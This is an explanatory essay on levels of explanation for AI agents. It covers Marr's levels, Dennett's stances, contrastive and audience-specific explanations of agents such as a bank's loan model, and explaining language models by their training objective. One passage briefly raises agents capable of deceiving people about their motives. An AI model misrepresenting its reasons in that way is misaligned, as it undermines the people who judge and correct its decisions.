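# Choosing a level of explanation for complex agents, and whether any class of agents is interpretable

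## What levels of explanation are

A level of explanation is a vocabulary for describing a system, together with the questions one can answer in that vocabulary. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) gives the example of an ordinary computer, which one can describe by its logic gates, the machine-language program it is running, the Lisp or Pascal program it is running, or the accounting job it is doing. These descriptions can all be true at once, but they answer different questions, so a list of gates is little help in finding out why the payroll came out wrong.

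An agent is a system that takes in observations and produces actions. A mouse is an agent, and so is a chess program, which observes its opponent's moves and makes its own. People disagree about whether an agent must also have goals, and this definition leaves that open. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action for each situation. The rule can take any form, such as a table, code, or the connection strengths in a neural network.

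Explaining an agent means answering a question about why or how it acts as it does. Writing out its full policy doesn't always do that. With a table of a chess program's replies to every possible position, a reader could predict the program's next move but would not learn why it plays that move.

A higher-level description leaves out detail on purpose. Someone who knows that a machine does arithmetic can predict its answer to a sum without knowing anything about semiconductors, and the same prediction holds for machines with quite different insides. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Leaving out the detail is safe only while the description stays close to what the system really does. In McClamrock's example, an adder that overflows only at enormous numbers still counts as an adder, but one that overflows at anything above 7 probably does not. He suspects that no general rule determines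 how close the match has to be.

An investigator who knows what a system is for can also tell which of its details matter. Someone who thought the heart was for making noise would study the resonant frequency of its chambers and the sounds of its valves, and could measure both correctly without learning that the heart pumps blood.

### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and was led to the scheme by disappointment with his field. By the early 1970s, physiologists recording from single nerve cells had found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark moving objects, and cells in the cortex that respond to hands. Marr argued that even finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would not explain why a brain should have such a cell or how to build one out of simpler cells. The discovery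 of hand detectors had not helped anyone program one. He thought the field lacked an analysis of the problem the cells were solving. He developed the idea with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s, and the version people now cite dates from 1982.

His illustration was the cash register at a supermarket checkout.

At the **computational level** one asks what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The cash register adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Marr listed four such expectations:

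- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the customer having spent nothing.

These expectations correspond to four properties of addition: a zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr called it a theorem that they define addition, which is a little too strong, because they are the axioms of a commutative group and other operations satisfy them too. A register that rolled over to zero at 100 dollars would meet all four expectations, but it would charge 10 dollars for a 60-dollar coat and a 50-dollar pair of shoes. Ruling it out requires another condition, such as that a priced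 item always raises the bill. This mistake doesn't undermine Marr's scheme, but it shows that a list of sensible requirements can seem to determine the computation when it does not.

The **algorithmic level** describes how the machine gets from input to output. A description at this level specifies a representation, which is a system of symbols for the things the process handles, and the steps for transforming it. For example, the number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are easy to recognize in binary. The steps also depend on the notation. The register can add Arabic numerals by starting with the rightmost digits and carrying when a sum exceeds 9, but this method doesn't work for Roman numerals.

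An explanation at the **implementation level** describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. In McClamrock's retelling of the example, a digit might be the position of a metal wheel with ten notches, or a pattern of electrical states in a circuit. A child adding on paper may follow the same method as the register without using any of the same parts.

A wrong total can come from an error at any of these levels. The shop may have chosen the wrong computation, such as taking a discount off the price after tax instead of before. The program may drop a carry, or a wheel may have a worn tooth. The customer sees a wrong bill in each case, but replacing the wheel won't correct a mistake in how the shop defined the discount.

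Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so that some facts about a system need an explanation at one level and not at the others. Afterimages, such as the spot one sees after staring at a light bulb, are explained mainly by the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Presumably some network in the brain has two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the geometrical fact that two different solid cubes fit the same drawing.

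He also gave the computational level a kind of priority. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because one needs aerodynamics to make sense of a feather's shape. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI systems that produce text. The computational level covers the task that training rewarded, chiefly predicting the next piece of a text. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that training produced, which nobody wrote down in advance. The implementation level covers the artificial neurons and the weighted connections between them.

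### Dennett's three stances

A decade before Marr's scheme appeared in full, the philosopher Dennett (1971) started from a different problem in *Intentional Systems*. He imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

When taking the **physical stance**, the player works out the machine's reply from its actual physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keypress through the circuits. This works in principle, but in practice it would be pointless because there would be far too many variables to calculate. People take the physical stance on computers mostly when something has broken and the cause is easy to find, such as when a machine doesn't respond because it is unplugged.

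From the **design stance**, the player ignores the physical details and relies on knowing what each part is for. A player who has the program can follow its instructions to work out the reply, provided that the machine does not malfunction. The description can be coarse or fine. Its smallest parts may be units that propose strategies and units that test their consequences, or multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. All of these are design-stance descriptions because the player assumes that each part will do its job.

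A player who takes the **intentional stance** asks what the best move would be, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make it. An intentional explanation treats a system as acting rationally on its beliefs and goals. The machine's information may include much more than the position on the board. Dennett points out that his forecast could depend on whether he thinks the computer has information about his inability to see four moves ahead or his weakness for exchanging knights for bishops.

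Each strategy that skips detail relies on an assumption. The design stance assumes that the parts work as designed, so it fails when one breaks, and only the physical stance can predict the breakdown. The intentional stance makes the same assumption and also assumes that the design is a good one. Somebody who predicts a chess program's move by looking for the best one won't anticipate a bug that makes the program throw away its queen. The stance also gives little help when the goals and information do not single out one best move, or when the person predicting plays worse chess than the machine.

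Dennett argued for using the intentional stance on the best chess computers because no other stance was manageable. Already in 1971, he judged these computers too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent who treated the machine as a rational player at least had a chance of avoiding defeat.

Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour someone can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that the computer really has them, and he did not mind if readers preferred to speak of belief-analogues or an information store; the predictions are the same either way. A thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of somebody who is trying to explain or predict its behaviour. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the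 design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

### Where the two schemes line up

It is tempting to lay one scheme on top of the other, and for a chess program the result looks tidy.

| Marr's level | What one asks about the chess program | Nearest stance |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What makes one move better than another, and why is that the thing to work out? | Intentional |
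| Algorithmic | How does it store positions and search through possible moves? | Design |
| Implementation | Which circuits carry out the search? | Physical |

The bottom two rows already don't match well. A wiring diagram that assigns a task to every transistor belongs to Marr's implementation level, but for Dennett it is a design description, because it assumes that each transistor does its job. The physical stance is used to describe this particular machine in its present condition, including any flood water in it.

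The top row matters more because Marr's computational level states a problem and its solution, and need not ascribe beliefs to anything. The theory of addition explains why a cash register should add, without assuming that the register wants the bill to be right. Similarly, one could define the best move in a chess position for a machine that has no information about its opponent, or without reference to any machine. An intentional prediction, by contrast, is about what a particular player will do, given what it knows and what it wrongly believes.

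Philosophers have disagreed about how close Marr's computational level is to Dennett's intentional one. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, report that Dennett later identified the two and thought Marr's name for the level misleading. They attribute the opposite view, that the computational level contains only mathematics, to Frances Egan. Their example is the retina. Marr described what it computes as ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the array of light intensities falling on the eye, G is a bell-shaped filter that blurs the image, ∗ applies the filter across the image, and ∇² takes a second derivative. The output crosses zero where the brightness of the blurred image changes most steeply. For Egan, the formula is the whole theory, and the fact that the inputs happen to represent light is a gloss added afterwards.

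Shagrir and Bechtel accept the formula as Marr's account of *what* the retina computes but argue that Egan leaves out the *why*. Marr himself held that calling those zero crossings "edges" requires an argument connecting them to edges in the world, such as the boundaries of objects. This seems the better reading of Marr, since it keeps both halves of his definition. It also shows that the computational level needs facts about the system's surroundings rather than attributions of belief. One can say that a state of the retina carries information about the edge of a table without saying that the retina has beliefs about tables.

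The schemes also differ in purpose. Marr held that a complete understanding requires answers at all three levels. Dennett was describing how to predict a system's behavior in practice, and one workable stance is enough for that.

### Three things called "level"

Marr's levels are degrees of abstraction. People also use "level" for physical size and for the relation of a part to a whole, and they switch between these uses without noticing. In *Levels*, Craver suggests three questions that reveal the switch: what kinds of item someone is sorting, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level.

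When levels are degrees of abstraction, each level is a description of the same system or a question about it, and a higher level leaves out more of how the system works. The method of carrying digits is above the notched wheel only in this sense, since the method is not bigger than the wheel and the wheel is not a part of it.

When levels are defined by size, the items ranked are things, and the ranking runs continuously across all of nature. Puffins and porcupines are at roughly the same level, and hydrogen and oxygen atoms share a much lower one, whether or not they are connected to one another.

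Another kind of level ranks parts below the wholes that contain them. The heart and kidneys are components of the circulatory system, and the kidney's filtering units are components of the kidney. This ranking is local. A filtering unit is at a lower level than the kidney that contains it, but the question of whether it is at the same level as a transistor in a chess computer has no answer, and Craver holds that levels of this kind do not need to provide one.

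The confusion distorts arguments about what an investigation has found. A researcher who moves from a whole brain to the retina has gone down in size and from whole to part, but can still ask a purely computational question there, as Marr did. *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning* rejects Marr's scheme for neuroscience because it places the whole field at the implementation level, although neuroscientists study everything from molecules to behaviour. That is a good objection to using Marr's levels to sort the parts of a brain, but it is much weaker if the levels are kinds of question.

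McClamrock had proposed that repair in 1991. He argues that a step from one of Marr's levels to the next mixes two changes. One is a change of grain, from larger working units to the smaller ones inside them, and the other is a change of context, from the role a thing plays in its surroundings to what it is by itself. Either can change without the other. For example, the same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. So McClamrock keeps three kinds of question but drops the idea of exactly three layers. A system may have many layers of organisation, as a computer does when one program runs inside another, and only investigation can show how many. At each layer one may ask about the structure itself, the role its parts play in the whole, and what its most basic operations consist of.

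Some writers would go further and give up levels altogether. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* argues that there are good reasons to doubt that levels are real, and notes that brain circuits and networks overlap and don't nest neatly inside one another. Craver thinks people can't abandon the metaphor of levels because it is too basic to how they organise the world, but he agrees that some uses of it distort, and he doesn't judge all its uses together. Whether levels are distinct matters most when explanations at different levels compete.

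### Two senses of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" also has two senses. In the first, a system is interpretable when a person can understand it. Ku and colleagues use this sense when they call artificial neural networks notoriously difficult to interpret, since what such a network has learned is stored in billions of weighted connections. Understanding in this sense depends on the person and their purpose. A cashier may understand a register well enough to spot a wrong total but not well enough to repair the machine. One narrow measure is simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out the system's output by following its rule. In the second sense, interpretability is a property of the system itself, regardless of who is trying to understand it, but people disagree about whether it can be.

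In the other sense, which comes from the philosophy of mind, a system is interpretable when someone can make sense of its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett's *True Believers* sets out two opposed views of belief. For a realist, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether they have caught a certain virus, because both questions concern an internal fact that observers can guess at more or less well. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether someone has style or talent. Dennett drew on both views, holding that belief is objective, but that only someone using the intentional strategy can detect it, and that the strategy's success confirms it. Testing such ascriptions is a separate and difficult problem.

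Neither sense implies the other. People could describe Dennett's chess computer in terms of goals and information even though, by his account, its own designers could no longer follow it from the design stance. A mechanical cash register is the reverse case. A patient person can learn how every wheel in it works, and assuming that the machine wants to reach the correct total would not improve any prediction. So people can easily talk about what an AI agent wants, but this is not evidence that anyone understands how it works.

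Anyone who has to explain an agent, or judge someone else's explanation, has to decide which level to work at. The same behavior may be explained by the task that shaped the agent, by goals and beliefs, by an algorithm or by physical parts, and these explanations can differ in what they predict and how one would check them. It might be possible to settle part of the question in advance for a whole policy class, which is a family of policies of one form, such as decision trees, linear rules or neural networks. If every policy in some class were interpretable, meaning that people can understand it, an engineer or regulator could certify an agent by checking which class its policy belongs to. But a policy's form does not determine who has to understand it or for what purpose, and whether any class could justify such certification is an open question.

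## Settling what is to be explained, and for whom

Someone who asks for an explanation of an agent usually wants one particular thing cleared up, and we need to know what it is before we can tell which level of explanation would help. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses an example from philosophy, the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer is that no one else was there. If the stress is on "apple", a good answer is that there was pie too, but Adam is watching his diet. Both answers could be true, but neither would help someone who had asked the other question.

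### Asking "why this rather than that?"

One way to find out what a person wants explained is to restate the question as a contrast, asking why the agent did this rather than that. The alternative that did not happen is called the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how much an explanation depends on the foil. BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents are programs that store beliefs and goals explicitly and choose among plans that a programmer has written. In the paper's example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee. It can use the free machine in the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card; a better machine in the office of a colleague called Ann; or a shop that charges. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

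If someone asks only why the agent fetched its own card, Winikoff's method gives six factors. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If they ask why it fetched its own card *rather than a colleague's*, only two factors remain, that it had a card and that it preferred to use that one. The other four would have been the same whichever card it took. Someone who asked why it didn't go to the shop would need one of those four, the preference for kitchen coffee.

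Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant as the full one grew.

People did not always prefer the shorter, contrastive explanation. Winikoff analysed 104 responses to a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation said why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it. Winikoff suspects that participants hadn't expected a toss, and the contrastive explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip.

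Participants who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who read full explanations did. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than participants who got no explanation, so trust is a poor test of whether an explanation has answered the question.

The person often doesn't state the foil, in which case Winikoff's method considers every possible foil and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them. A prototype household robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses a list of expected behaviours and offers an explanation when it is about to do something that isn't on the list. It may be simpler to ask the person. In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (2021), Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues argue that explanation should be a conversation in which the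 explainer gradually finds out what the other person has understood and how specific an answer they need.

A contrast can also exclude too much. An applicant rejected by a bank's model might ask which small changes to their details would have led to approval. Räz points out that this question takes the model for granted, when the applicant's best complaint may be that the bank should have used a different one. He therefore denies that all explanations are contrastive and thinks an open question is sometimes better. But asking why the bank used this model rather than another also draws a contrast, so the main danger is settling on the first foil that comes to mind.

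### One action, a pattern or a capacity

The question also needs a scope. It may be about a single action, such as why a chess program gave up its queen on move 20. It may be about a pattern of behaviour, such as why the program so often gives up pieces for an attack, or about a capacity, such as how it can play well in positions it has never encountered.

In *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, Gimenez-Abalos (2024) notes that common methods explain a single action by showing which features of the situation mattered to it, and that people can't work out a whole course of action from such explanations. They have to guess the agent's purpose, and may guess wrong by treating the agent as if it were human. Gimenez-Abalos is developing a method whose explanations can cover more than one action. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, it can explain that the agent will move right, then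 down, and then interact with an object, in order to deliver soup.

Räz observes that a full policy is often too complex to grasp, so people have to settle for particular cases. Questions about capacities can need a different kind of evidence. For example, neural networks often do well on new examples even when they have so many adjustable connections, compared with the number of examples they learned from, that one would expect them to fit those examples and fail on new ones. Räz wrote in 2024 that nobody had a satisfactory explanation for this, and he expected an eventual one to be at least partly statistical. Theorems show that networks can represent a very wide range of functions, but they do not explain how training finds a good one.

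### Matching questions to people

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik argues that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person doesn't know the things they would need to cite to explain it. These may be physical parts, learned representations, or features of the world such as an applicant's income. Access to everything inside a system isn't enough to explain it, since engineers can usually read every connection weight in their network and still be unable to predict what it will do.

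Zednik takes a list of six roles from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues and matches each to a question from Marr's levels. His example is a system that learned from past loans to estimate the risk of lending to a new applicant.

| Role | In the bank's case | Main question | Something they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | What? | Dates of birth go in with the year first |
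| Executor | Employee who decides using the score | Why? | A score of 0.794 means high risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why? | Which factors led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | Past applicant whose records trained the system | Why? | Which of their personal data the bank holds |
| Examiner | Auditor or regulator | Why? | Whether the system links foreign birth with risk |
| Creator | Engineer | How, and sometimes where? | Which internal variables lead from the data to the score |

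Marr's computational level covers both the "what" and the "why" questions. Much of the answer to a "why" question lies outside the system, in the regularity in the world that its behaviour follows. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Someone could answer the "what" question by correctly describing the network's output for every photograph, yet not notice that the output depended on the weather.

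Zednik turns this into a four-step procedure. One first identifies the person, then the questions they are likely to ask, then the kind of facts that would answer them, and only then chooses a technique for finding those facts.

A person's role is a good first guide to their question, but it doesn't determine it. Zednik allows that applicants may ask "where?" if they want to know which country's laws protect their data. Räz makes the more important point that what a person wants explained can differ from what the explanation has to draw on. An applicant may care only about the refusal but still need facts about the model's internal workings, or about how the bank trained it, to understand why they were refused.

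### Explanations built from an agent's logs

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, also assign levels to audiences, but they base the levels on how people build software. The implementation level, for developers, uses the terms of the programming language. The design level, for designers, uses beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level, for end users and domain experts, describes what the system is supposed to do for them.

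They generate the explanations from logs, as follows:

1. A logger attached to each agent records what it perceives, the messages it receives, changes to its beliefs, the plans it selects, and the actions it starts, finishes or fails to complete.
2. The tool turns these records into implementation-level events, and mapping functions build design-level events out of them, such as the adoption of a new goal.
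3. At each level, an explanation function links an event to its causes. At the design level, for example, it traces an action to a new intention, and the intention to a new goal.
4. The tool writes the events out as sentences, which form a narrative. A user who asks about one event receives the part of the narrative that led to it.

The shared vocabulary can mislead. Yan and colleagues' implementation level describes a program rather than hardware, so it is closer to Marr's algorithmic level than to his implementation level. Their levels also describe the same run of a program with different amounts of detail, whereas Zednik's "why" question is about how the system's behaviour fits the world. The log of a loan agent could show that it classed an applicant as a bad risk, but not whether people like her repay their loans. Yan and colleagues' prototype covers only the implementation and design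 levels, and they leave the domain level, which is meant for end users, for future work.

The method is easiest to apply when an agent stores its beliefs and goals as separate items that a logger can record. Agents built on language models usually don't. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) works from the record of such an agent's actions and the results it got back. Its method splits the user's request into separate requirements and checks, at each step, whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met and whether anything in the record supports this. For example, an agent might book a hotel as pet-friendly when nothing it had read mentioned pets. This method would flag the missing evidence but would not check whether the hotel accepts pets.

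### How far an answer may depend on the asker

Räz thinks that some dependence on context is necessary. The contrast, the kind of model, the purpose of the question and the audience's knowledge all affect which answer is appropriate. But he rejects what he calls radical context dependence, in which the context also decides what counts as an admissible answer. An explanation therefore isn't good just because it satisfies the person who asked. For example, an applicant can ask which small changes would have reversed a refusal, and has some freedom over what counts as small, but the right answer still depends on the model's boundary between approval and refusal, which the applicant's preferences can't change.

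An explanation has to be both understandable and grounded in fact, and Räz argues that these requirements are in tension. A simplified account can mislead a layperson who doesn't know what it leaves out, but listing every omission would overload them again. He suggests that an expert could guide the person through what was left out, according to their goals, although this costs much more than sending everyone the same letter.

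### When beliefs and goals are enough

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) asks what an explanation must contain for someone to judge whether an automated decision is justified. He argues that it is often enough to describe the system as if it had beliefs and desires, provided the description matches what the system does. For a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, the beliefs would be the facts of the case and the generalisations the tool learned from past cases, and the desire would be to assign a score.

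He gives three reasons. First, when a machine takes over an official's job, the same standards should apply unless something about the machine calls for different ones, and people accept reasons from officials without understanding their brains. Second, short explanations can be more informative. If a council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from its two or three main considerations than they would from scans of the members' brains. Third, if the stated reasons would let someone predict the same decision in the same circumstances, this is evidence that those reasons actually influenced the decision.

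Such an explanation may show that a decision was unjustified. Zerilli imagines a risk tool that associates a prisoner's Hispanic heritage, and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with high criminality. The prisoner could challenge the score on those grounds without knowing how the network works internally.

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation:

- The explanation by beliefs and desires may not predict the system's decisions reliably.
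- The system may be so simple that it hardly makes decisions at all. In that case a full account is usually easy to give.
- People may know the system's reason but not what to make of it. One medical system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely cause was that asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment, and a doctor who knew only about the link might have concluded that they needed less.
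- Someone may need to repair, control or improve the system.

His argument is weakest on prediction. He asks only that these explanations predict no worse than the reasons human officials give, and admits that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons predict. An explanation can predict correctly while citing the wrong factor. In his example, a model uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, and the explanation cites race. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It could alert a prisoner to a possible injustice, but an engineer who tried to fix the model by removing race would find no such input.

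Zerilli also limits the argument to systems that learn from labelled examples, and assumes that they are too simple to deceive anyone about their motives. The argument therefore doesn't support accepting the stated reasons of an agent capable of such deception.

Zednik criticised an earlier paper by Zerilli and others for treating opacity as a minor obstacle and overlooking how many kinds of people deal with these systems. This criticism mostly does not apply to the 2022 argument, which concerns only people judging a decision.

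### One refusal, three questions

Suppose a bank uses an agent, trained on the bank's past loans, to approve or refuse new ones. The agent refuses an applicant who has changed address three times in two years.

The applicant asks why the agent refused her rather than approving her. The bank reruns her application, changing one detail at a time, and finds that the agent would have approved it if she had moved only once. The bank can tell her that the agent treats frequent moves as a sign that a borrower won't repay. Here an explanation of Zerilli's kind is probably enough. If the bank counted a misspelt address as a move, she can demand a correction. She can also ask why the bank uses a model that counts moves at all.

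An auditor asks why the agent refuses foreign-born applicants more often than other people with similar incomes and debts. This question is about a pattern, so the auditor can't answer it from one application. Suppose the auditor examines 10,000 decisions and finds that the agent refused 30% of foreign-born applicants and 18% of comparable others, but that the gap almost disappears among people who had moved equally often. Moving would then account for most of the gap, even if the agent never received anyone's place of birth. The auditor would still need repayment records to find out whether people who move often default more, and would have to consider whether the law allows the bank to use that fact.

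An engineer who has to correct the behaviour asks how the agent gets from an address history to a refusal. Deleting the address field might not work, because the network may infer frequent moves from other details, such as changes of employer. The engineer therefore looks for internal variables that combine these details, switches them off and checks which decisions change.

All three answers can be true, but it is a mistake to answer one person's question at another's level. If the bank sends the applicant a description of the network's internal variables, she won't know whether to correct her file or complain. If the engineer learns only that frequent moves count against people, he or she won't know which part of the network to change. The auditor is most likely to be misled, because the applicant's kind of answer looks like evidence. The bank could give a true reason for every refusal,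 such as income, debts or changes of address, and the auditor could read them all without discovering that the agent refuses foreign-born applicants more often.

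## Explaining an agent by the task it was trained on

Suppose the bank trained its loan agent to copy its loan officers' past decisions. We would expect the agent to repeat the officers' prejudices, because copying them lowers its error in training. If the bank instead trained it to predict which borrowers repay, we would expect it to be least reliable about the kinds of people the bank had always refused, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Both expectations come from the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts a system to raise or lower, and neither requires looking inside the agent.

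This is explanation at Marr's computational level. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) calls it the teleological approach, from the Greek word for goal, and compares it with reasoning in biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. A biologist who knew how each bird feeds could have predicted this without studying either bird's brain.

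### From the objective to a prediction

For a language model, the procedure goes as follows:

1. State the problem that training posed. This includes the task, the examples and the kind of machinery available. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the main task was to predict the next word, the examples were Internet text, and the machinery was a neural network.
2. Work out what an ideal solver of that problem would do.
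3. Look for places where this differs from what users expect. Someone who can decode one message in a simple cipher can usually decode any other, so users may expect the same of a model.
4. Test the model on pairs of cases that differ only in the feature that should matter.

McCoy and colleagues predict that language models find some cases harder than others, not that they can't do the harder ones. A model that decodes 90% of improbable sentences may therefore still fit the prediction if it decodes 99% of probable ones. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend such experiments as behavioural science. The researcher changes one aspect of the prompt, keeps the rest fixed and makes a claim that the result could refute. Unlike a psychologist, the researcher can also repeat the test on the same subject with a small change.

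### Why a probable answer should be easier

A next-word predictor has to find a likely continuation of the text it receives. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input follows this proportion:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term, P(output), is how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of what came before it. This term matters when several continuations would fit, but some tasks have only one correct answer. For example, the rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so an enciphered message has exactly one correct decoding. P(input | output) is then 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so P(output) should make no difference.

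McCoy and colleagues argue that the output's probability as a piece of text will matter in practice, because a trained network is unlikely to have estimated P(input | output) perfectly. Suppose the network's estimate is 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.05 for a near miss, but the near miss is 100 times as probable as a piece of text. Multiplying each estimate by the sentence's probability gives a ratio of 0.9 to 5, so the network chooses the near miss. In one test, GPT-4 decoded the unusual name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

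They make two further predictions. Tasks that are common in Internet text should be easier than equally complex tasks that are rare, because training includes more examples of them. Probable inputs should also be easier than improbable ones, but this effect should be smaller, since it arises only when the task depends on experience with those particular words. The claim is only that a model's errors should resemble those of a system that multiplies two probabilities together, whether or not the model actually does so.

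### GPT-4 and the models that followed

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of sentences while keeping the task the same. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words to make a third, even less probable set.

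The table gives some of GPT-4's results. The counting figures come from Ku and colleagues, who attribute the gap to 30 appearing more often in text than 29.

| Task | Easier case | Accuracy | Harder case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | The answer is 30 | 97% | The answer is 29 | 17% |
| Decoding rot-13 | Probable sentence | 51% | Improbable word sequence | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable result | 97% | Improbable result | 53% |
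| Translating into Pig Latin | Usual version | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, which suggests that it had access to individual letters even though language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. The study's journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the predicted effects in these models too.

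These results come from older models. Companies have since used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to further train many models to write out their working before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early model of this kind, OpenAI's o1. Overall, o1 did much better, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

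The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared with o1. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the much rarer task of using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. On a harder sorting test, in which all the words began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Two tasks can therefore differ in difficulty even when a model scores nearly 100% on both, and the difference can show up in the number of tokens it uses or in its scores on harder examples.

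The evidence from later reasoning models is more mixed. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on a similar cipher. The model decoded a message correctly, but its working contained repeated doubts about the answer because it did "not make sense in English". We would expect such doubts from a model biased towards probable text. R1 also failed all five attempts to encode twelve letters that spelled no English words, getting one or two letters wrong each time. That result is weaker evidence for the bias because the test didn't include a comparison with ordinary words.

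Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated symbols in longer and longer lists. The models counted exactly up to some limit and then suddenly jumped to preferred numbers, most often 500. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens, but their limits rose only slightly or even fell. The preference for round numbers fits the argument about probable outputs, but we could not predict from that argument that counting would break down suddenly, or at what list length. Dai and Fan attribute the breakdown to a limited supply of internal states that work somewhat like fingers in finger counting. This claim needs evidence from inside the model.

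### Checking whether probabilities fit together

An explainer can also test whether a system follows the rules that an ideal solver would follow. Ku and colleagues give the example of asking a model for P(A) and P(not A) and checking whether they add up to 1. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4, the two numbers cannot both come from one consistent set of probabilities.

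This test is easy to pass, however. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used more demanding ones on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers in sums that should equal zero. One was:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers missed zero in a regular way. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the larger the result, as psychologists had already found with people. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a judge imagines N cases of an event and then moves the resulting estimate towards one half. If θ is the judge's underlying probability and β is the strength of the pull, the average answer is:

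N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so every answer contains an extra 0.1. In the sum above, two of these extras are added and one is subtracted, so the total is 0.1 instead of zero. But P(A) + P(not A) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the simplest test can't detect this bias, or a system that answers 0.5 to every question.

A violation shows that the answers don't fit any consistent set of probabilities, but it doesn't show why. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, predicts the same pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths say that their data don't distinguish between the two theories. A violation also doesn't show that a model is bad at its training task. People write down incoherent judgments, so a perfect predictor of human text would sometimes reproduce them. Anyone explaining the model by its task therefore has to say whether the ideal is predicting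 text or reasoning correctly about the world. A model can also pass the test and still be wrong, for example by giving a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails.

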